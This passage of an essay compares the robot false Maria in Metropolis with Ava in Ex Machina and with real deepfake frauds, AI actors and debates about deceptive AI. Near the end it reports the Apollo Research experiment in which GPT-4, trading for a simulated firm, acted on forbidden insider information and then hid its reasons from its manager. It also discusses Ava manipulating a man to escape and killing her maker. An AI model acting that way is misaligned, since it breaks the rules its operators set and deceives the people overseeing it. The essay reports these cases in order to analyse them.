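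Ava also differs from the false Maria in carrying out her own plan rather than her maker's. Rotwang tells his robot to destroy the city, and it obeys, though people often mistake it for a runaway machine like Ava. Nathan's real test is whether Ava can use Caleb to get out, but he doesn't mean her to succeed. She wants to be free, and she kills Nathan, who built her.

Critics disagree about whether this makes Ava another dangerous seductress. The *Interview* magazine piece *Alex Garland* praises the film and says it is not a cautionary tale, but it also describes Ava's "slow seduction" of both Caleb and the audience. That description brings her close to Huyssen's vamp, a beautiful machine that ruins the men who desire her.

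The opposing view is that Nathan is to blame. A review in Strange Horizons emphasizes his total control over Ava, including his decision to make her heterosexual and able to enjoy sex. It quotes a conversation in which Ava asks whether she will be switched off. Caleb replies that it isn't up to him, and she asks, "Why is it up to anyone?" If Ava seduces Caleb, she uses abilities Nathan gave her to escape from a room he locked. File 770's *Ex Machina Probes the Mind Within the Machine* describes the film as mostly about how terrible people are, but also objects to the narrow, white standard of beauty that Ava meets.

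The plot supports the second view, because everything Ava does to Caleb follows from what Nathan has done to her. The images are harder to defend against File 770's criticism, because although Nathan chose Ava's looks in the story, the film-makers chose them too. Whitehurst told Edwards that the team worked hard to give her "a lot of feminine beauty", since viewers had to believe that a man could fall in love with her. Gizmodo asked Garland why the most sexualized scenes, such as the one in which Ava puts clothes on over her artificial limbs, are also the ones that draw attention to the machine. The exposed machinery may make viewers uneasy about looking, but the film still invites them to look, much as Lang's film does during the dance at Yoshiwara. The big change from *Metropolis* is in the ending, where nobody burns Ava. If Huyssen is right that destroying the robot lets the audience relax,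 viewers of *Ex Machina* don't get that relief.

Rotwang, the Stepford husbands, Tyrell and Nathan are all men, as are most makers of AI in film. Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023), in *Who Makes AI?*, examined 142 influential films from 1920 to 2020 and counted 116 AI scientists and other AI professionals, of whom nine (8 per cent) were women. The first woman to create an AI was Frau Farbissina in the comedy *Austin Powers* (1997), who built a squad of "fembots". These figures cover only the makers, so they don't show how often the female machines are seductresses, but they suggest that stories about a man and the woman he has manufactured are very common in cinema.

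Later films have told that story from the machine's side. Den of Geek's *Why The Stepford Wives Is So Chillingly Relevant Today* connects Levin's idea with *Ex Machina* and with *Companion* (2025), in which a young woman named Iris learns that she is a robot and that her boyfriend, Josh, controls her through his phone. Josh has secretly changed her settings so that she will kill a rich man whose money he wants. His plan is closer to Rotwang's use of his robot than anything in *Ex Machina*, because he turns a machine into a weapon and expects it to take the blame. Unlike the false Maria, Iris discovers what he has done and takes over the controls.

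## The false Maria in writing about deepfakes and deceptive AI

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit member who, in late 2017, began posting pornographic videos in which software had put actresses' faces on other women's bodies. Rotwang similarly gives his robot Maria's face, so journalists could use *Metropolis* to illustrate deepfakes, though they didn't always do so. Around 2021, National Catholic Register's *‘Sophia’ and Summoning the Demon* compared Lang's robot with Sophia, a talking machine that Hanson Robotics had built and was planning to mass-produce. In 2022 Terry Matthew, in *In Defense of the Machines*, an essay for a new soundtrack to the film, was reminded of the crowd that stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and likened Donald Trump to Rotwang.

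Belshaw's *The 'threat' of fictional and factual fembots* quotes the technology site 404 Media, probably from 2024, describing the robot as a replica of Rotwang's dead lover, Hel, "a deepfake, basically". The label fits better later in the story. Rotwang knows that Hel is dead and isn't trying to pass the robot off as her to anyone else, so the fraud starts only when he gives it the face of Maria, a living woman whom thousands of people trust.

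### Where the year 2026 comes from

Articles about the film multiplied in 2026, mostly because their writers believed that the story takes place in that year. Slessor's *Metropolis's prophetic vision of chaotic skylines and unequal social conditions still resonates* (2026) opens with the date. Moviepilot's *Legendärer Sci-Fi-Film stellte sich vor 99 Jahren vor* (2026) describes the film as getting life in 2026 frighteningly right. The novel's centenary that year gave culture editors another reason to commission articles.

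The date 2026 doesn't come from von Harbou. Her foreword begins "This book is not of to-day or of the future" and adds that it tells of no place. The film's title cards don't give a year either, and the first reviewers had to guess. Five days after the premiere, Max Feige complained in the Berlin trade paper *Der Film* that the film combined the achievements of "the year 2000" with a view of labour that was fifty years out of date. He would hardly have written 2000 if a title card had said 2026. In the same issue, his colleague Hans-Walther Betz called the film's world timeless.

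The year 2026 seems to come from an American paperback that Ace Books published in 1963. Its front matter, reproduced in the free online text of von Harbou's novel, has the heading "The World of 2026 A.D." above a few lines of publisher's praise. Those lines mention the film and the novel's lasting reputation, so von Harbou can't have written them in 1926. Her own note, which disclaims any date, comes directly below them. Giorgio Moroder's 1984 version of the film added a title card with the same year.

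Scholars have repeated it too. Magid's *Better than the Book* (2006) places the novel in 2026 and quotes the foreword in the next sentence. She was citing the 1963 edition, which probably explains the slip, and a page earlier she gave the script's year as 2000. The bookseller Blackwell's synopsis begins by setting the story in 2026 and ends with von Harbou's statement that it is not of the future. Matthew has also seen the year 3000 given.

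The mistake limits what the anniversary articles can claim. Cosimo Damiano Damato, in Domani's *Metropolis ha compiuto un secolo. E non ci siamo salvati dalla distopia*, finds it shocking that von Harbou imagined our present exactly a hundred years ahead, but she made no such forecast. The film historian Tom Gunning, whom Magid cites, takes the foreword to mean that the story comments on its own time. Comparisons with today can still be good, but they have to be based on the plot rather than on a supposed prediction.

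Supercar Blondie's *How close are we to how the 1927 film Metropolis imagined* credits the film with predicting deepfakes. The idea of a false copy of a virtuous woman was already very old. In Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene* (1590), a sorcerer makes a spirit look like the heroine, Una, so that her knight will think she has betrayed him. Lang and von Harbou added the idea of an engineer copying a political speaker on behalf of an employer.

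### One robot, four fears

Six articles from 2024 to 2026 show how much writers differ over what the robot stands for. The articles are a small, hand-picked set, so they can't show which fear is most common.

Impersonation is the main fear in Miscelana's *How Metropolis Anticipated the World in 2026*, a blog post from 3 January 2026. The blogger admits that no humanoid robots are leading revolutions, but points to deepfakes, synthetic voices and automated stories that can spread panic or hatred around the world: "The method is the same. Only the interface has changed." The post also describes the false Maria as ruling by the appearance of legitimacy, which is accurate, since the workers follow the robot because they already follow Maria.

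The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle published the widest-ranging of the six on 13 March. Glasenapp (2026), in *Fritz Lang's 'Metropolis'*, explains that the plan succeeds because the workers cannot tell human from android. He then discusses unemployment, citing the entrepreneur Matt Shumer's warning that mass layoffs could reach office workers within a year or two, and the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to wipe out their makers. His own plot summary supports only the first of these three fears. He says that the city's leader orders the copy, so the robot isn't turning on its makers of its own accord. The workers in *Metropolis* are overworked, in ten-hour shifts, rather than unemployed.

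The fear of losing jobs to machines does have a source in the cut version of the film. In *Very Old is New Again*, an article for the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, Magnuson argues that one line is enough to prove the film's relevance. In that line, the inventor Rotwang boasts of a machine "that never tires or makes a mistake". The line comes from the American title cards of 1927, which replaced Rotwang's lines about Hel, but it does show that Americans in the 1920s could already imagine robots taking over factory work.

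Open Culture's *Fritz Lang First Depicted Artificial Intelligence on Film in Metropolis (1927)* (May 2024) draws on the same tradition. It quotes a technology writer who says the tireless robot "sows havoc in the city" even before it becomes Maria. Alessandro Palomba is closer to Glasenapp in Secolo d'Italia's *Da Metropolis a Terminator* (20 September 2026). He treats the false Maria as an ancestor of cinema's robots and, later, its artificial intelligences, but concedes that the film wasn't about AI in today's sense. Both articles are examples of the fear of losing control.

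The two remaining writers make little use of the robot. Farías (2026), in *Metrópolis, una ciudad futura creada hace 100 años*, which the Mexican newspaper La Razón published on 4 July, begins with the slave-like labour that keeps the beautiful city running. On 2 September Damato made a similar argument in Domani about the people on Asian assembly lines, whose faces and voices nobody knows. This is perhaps the soundest of the six readings, because it doesn't depend on an android, a forecast or a guess about what a machine wants. In von Harbou's first chapter, the workers already file into the machine halls as "living food".

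### Artificial actresses

The false Maria also appears in arguments about artificial performers. Stage and Cinema's *Hollywood’s New Stars Have No Heartbeat* traces a line from the robot through Ava in *Ex Machina* to Tilly Norwood, an "actress" made entirely with AI. The article is unsigned and includes a friendly passage on AI girlfriend services, so it isn't a neutral source. It also calls Maria "a revolutionary woman", but the real Maria tells the workers to wait, and only her robot copy urges them to revolt.

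Smith (2025), in *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood*, reports that the Dutch comedian and technologist Eline Van der Velden developed Norwood with her production company, Particle6. In late September 2025 she told a conference in Zurich that talent agencies were interested. Stage and Cinema doubts that they were, but there was clearly a backlash. Smith's headline quotes one reaction, that it was no surprise for the first big AI actor to be "a young woman they can fully control". By July 2026, Euronews' *Umstrittene KI-Schauspielerin Tilly Norwood gibt Filmdebüt* (2026) had announced the character's first feature film, *Misaligned*.

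That remark about control would suit Rotwang, but the comparison is otherwise weak, since Norwood doesn't pass for any particular woman and the publicity depends on everyone knowing that the character is artificial. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected that the software was trained on the work of countless performers without permission or pay. That complaint is partly about copying but mainly about labour, which makes Norwood more like the worker-replacing robot of the American cut than the impostor in the catacombs.

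Stage and Cinema briefly mentions a closer case. In 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice for its GPT-4o model that sounded to many people like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her* and had turned down the company's request to use her voice. OpenAI said that the voice belonged to another actress, and withdrew it. But nobody used the voice to make people believe that Johansson herself was talking to them, whereas the false Maria's purpose is to be mistaken for the real Maria.

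### Two deepfakes and the false Maria

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud. On a video call that followed, everyone else was fake, but they looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts. The Hong Kong police described the case that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

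Much of this matches *Metropolis*. The criminals stole real people's likenesses and exploited an employee's trust in superiors and colleagues. They planned the fraud and stood to gain from it, as Fredersen does when he orders the copy. The employee's first doubt also resembles Freder's in the novel. Both correctly notice that the request is out of character, but a familiar face outweighs their reasoning.

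Unlike the false Maria, who deceives a crowd in the catacombs alone, the impostors on the Arup call were a group deceiving one real person. Rotwang could never have created such a group. He spent years and lost a hand making a single robot, which has to walk down to the workers and speak to them in person. A forger today can fake a whole meeting from recordings and try again with another company the next morning.

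A newer case is politically closer to the film. Shortly before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a fake news bulletin appeared on Facebook in which the candidate Catherine Connolly seemed to announce her withdrawal. Like Fredersen's robot, the video used a popular speaker's face to break up her following. Unlike the robot, it didn't need a gathered crowd, because anyone could share it with people the forger had never met. Connolly denounced it, told voters she was still running, and won with 63 per cent of first-preference votes. She had been well ahead in the polls, so her victory doesn't prove that the video was harmless.

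Unlike Maria, Connolly could answer. Rotwang locks the real Maria in his house before he sends out the copy, so the workers cannot ask her anything. The deception depends on this kidnapping, which is easy to overlook because it seems to be in the film for suspense. The Arup employee learned the truth by checking with head office. Forgers who can't lock up the person they imitate have to get what they want before anyone calls to check, which may be why they so often insist on secrecy and haste.

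### Misuse and misalignment

People who study the dangers of AI often distinguish misuse from misalignment. Misuse is harm an AI system does because a person directs it to. Misalignment is harm it does because its own aims or behaviour depart from what its makers and users intended. Deepfake fraud is misuse, since the software produces the face the criminals ask for.

*Metropolis* is also a story of misuse, because the robot carries out Rotwang's secret orders. Two days after the 1927 premiere, when the film was still complete, a reviewer in the communist newspaper *Die Rote Fahne* described both Fredersen's order and Rotwang's hidden plan for revenge. The reviewer followed the plot easily but disliked nearly everything about it. Matthew, who watched the restored film, agrees that the robot is "only doing what it's told" and sees the film as a story about technology that heartless men control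 all too well.

The blogger Miscelana argues instead that the machine becomes a threat to the system that built it, whereas real technology rarely escapes the control of the elite: "Lang feared loss of control. We fear efficiency." Fredersen does lose control, but to Rotwang, who works for him and holds a grudge. Only the shortened prints suggest that the machine itself escapes control.

In a 2023 experiment, an AI model lied without being told to, whereas the false Maria deceives people on Rotwang's orders. None of these writers draws this contrast. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company. The model acted on an inside tip, although its manager had made clear that the company did not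 allow this, and then usually hid the real reason for the trade from the manager.

### A useful warning or a misleading one

The film holds up well as a warning about impersonation. The workers mistakenly judge a speech by the speaker's face, and trusting familiar faces also led the Arup employee to drop a correct suspicion. Lang and von Harbou also make clear that the deception works because the workers' hardship is real. The audience sees Fredersen order the impersonation, so it learns to ask who commissioned the fake. That is a better question than whether the machine is wicked, though viewers of a real deepfake often can't answer it.

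The first problem with the comparison is that the false Maria has a body, and AI can deceive without one. Glasenapp remarks that nobody has yet seen an android that appears flawlessly human. That is little reassurance, because the people who defrauded Arup needed only a video call, and the model in Apollo's experiment had no face. The National Catholic Register's writer felt a shiver at the sight of Sophia, a robot that looks like a person but was never a very plausible impostor. The National Film and Sound Archive of Australia, introducing a clip of the Metropolis robot's awakening, points to a "spark of consciousness in its eyes", but looking for signs in the eyes would not help anyone detect deception by a system that works through text and code.

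Viewers of *Metropolis* can always recognize the false Maria by Brigitte Helm's smirk. A silent film could hardly have distinguished her from the real Maria any other way, and Lang (1926), in *The Future of the Feature Film in Germany*, called the rediscovery of the human face the first great gift of cinema. The fakes on the Arup call gave no such sign, so the film may leave people more confident than they should be that they would notice a fake.

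The burning misleads in a similar way, since there is only one false Maria and the fire destroys it. Deleting a fraudulent video doesn't remove the copies other people have saved or the software that made it. On balance, the film is still a good way to explain a deepfake if the writer mentions how cheap the copies have become to make. It is a bad way to explain misalignment, for which Ava from *Ex Machina*, a robot with plans of its own, would be a better example.
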